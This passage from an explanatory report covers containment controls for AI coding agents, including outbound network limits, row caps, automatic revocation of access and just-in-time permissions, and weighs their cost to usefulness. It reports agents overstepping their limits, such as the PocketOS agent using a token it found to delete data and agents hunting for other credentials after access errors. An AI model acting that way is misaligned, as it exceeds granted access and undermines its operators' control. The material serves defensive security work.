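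An outbound limit blocks connections from the agent's machine to any address the company hasn't approved. The NCSC recommends denying connections by default, with a list of exceptions or a proxy, a program that checks requests before passing them on. This can also prevent some deletions. If the PocketOS agent had been unable to contact Railway, it couldn't have used the token it found. But an agent that deploys software to Railway needs that connection.

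Stolen data can also leave through an approved address. If an agent uses Amazon's file storage, the network has to allow connections to that service, where an attacker can also rent storage. AWS recommends a data perimeter, a set of rules that can restrict the agent to storage the company trusts. Those rules would not have stopped the Supabase leak, because the agent put the secrets in the database it was supposed to use, where the attacker could read them.

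Outbound limits slow routine work. The agent can't read documentation or install a package from an unlisted site until someone approves the address, and each approval weakens the limit a little.

Caps limit how much data an agent can take before somebody notices. A cap of 100 rows per query is weak by itself, because an agent could copy the ticket company's 70,000 records in 700 queries, and AWS warns that agents can make thousands of calls in seconds. A daily cap of 5,000 rows would stretch the theft to 14 days. If the company took two days to respond, about as long as Hugging Face may have taken to respond over its weekend, it would lose 10,000 records instead of 70,000.

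The database or a gateway has to count the rows, since an agent could get around a counter in its own software. The cap should also apply to all of the agent's credentials together, or the agent could get more rows with each new credential. A cap offers little protection for small, valuable tables, because a table of 20 passwords fits under any practical limit. It mainly hinders exports and migrations, which need every row. It interferes less with reports, because the database can add up 20,000 orders and return one total.

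### Revoking access automatically

Many of these events happen too fast for a person to interrupt. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. In December 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) called for faster containment of intrusions by agents (Eddy, 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*).

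Revoking an approval is most useful when damage builds up over many calls. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer quoted in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), warns that an agent can decide wrongly and then make things worse with further actions based on that decision. A rule that stopped such an agent after its first unexpected deletion couldn't undo that deletion, but it could save everything else.

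The company's response should depend on the suspected harm. If an agent seems to be deleting the wrong things, reducing it to read-only access prevents further deletions and lets it help with the investigation. If it seems to be stealing data, read-only access would still let it copy the data, so the company should revoke all its access.

Revoking the agent's role may not be enough, because the agent may have found other credentials. The NCSC advises companies to make sure they can halt an agent immediately, if necessary by restricting its network access and its connection to the systems that run the model. Without the model, the agent can't choose another call, whatever credentials it has collected. A script it has already started could keep running, so it is safer to cut its network access as well. The rules also have to be outside the agent's control. The Australian Signals Directorate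 recommends that agents be unable to change their own privileges or write to logs.

A false alarm can itself do damage. An operator can give the credential back within minutes, but if the agent was partway through changing a database, someone may have to repair it by hand. An attacker who knows the rule could trigger it on purpose to cause an outage. After a real incident, restoring access too early could let it happen again. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary advice mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents, includes checking and strengthening containment before letting agents resume work.

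### What tight limits cost in usefulness

Companies give agents broad access because it saves time, and an agent under all these limits might not be worth having. The government guidance does little to address this concern. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. Taken literally, this would rule out much of the work that developers now give to coding agents. The guidance also contains no measurements of how much harm or useful work its limits would prevent.

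Limits that are too tight can also backfire. An agent that keeps getting access errors may look for another credential, as the agent at PocketOS did, and a frustrated developer may give it an administrator's login. A somewhat looser limit that people leave in place is probably safer than a strict one they regularly bypass.

But the objection applies to some controls much more than others. Soft delete, independent backups and restore tests take nothing useful away from the agent, and they would have greatly reduced the damage at PocketOS even if its agent had kept all its access. With separate accounts, an agent can have almost complete freedom in staging. Read-only access is enough for many investigations, including those by the agent that handles Kiro's alarms. The loss of usefulness comes mostly from limiting outbound access and changes to production.

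For production changes, AWS suggests just-in-time access, which gives an agent extra permissions for one operation and then removes them automatically. The ticket company's agent could develop a database change in staging with few restrictions. Once a person approved the change, the agent could receive a 15-minute role that can alter one production table but can't delete the database or access the backups. If the change was wrong, the company could restore the table from the previous night's copy. Tying the approval to the exact change, as in KedgeFlow, would restrict the agent further.

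The Australian Signals Directorate recommends giving an agent little autonomy at first, then expanding or withdrawing it as its record develops. A clean record justifies some permissions better than others, because a company can tolerate a rare deletion if it can restore what was lost, but it can't reverse even one leak of customers' data. It therefore makes sense to accept more inconvenience from limits on reading and sending private records than from limits on changing things the company can restore.
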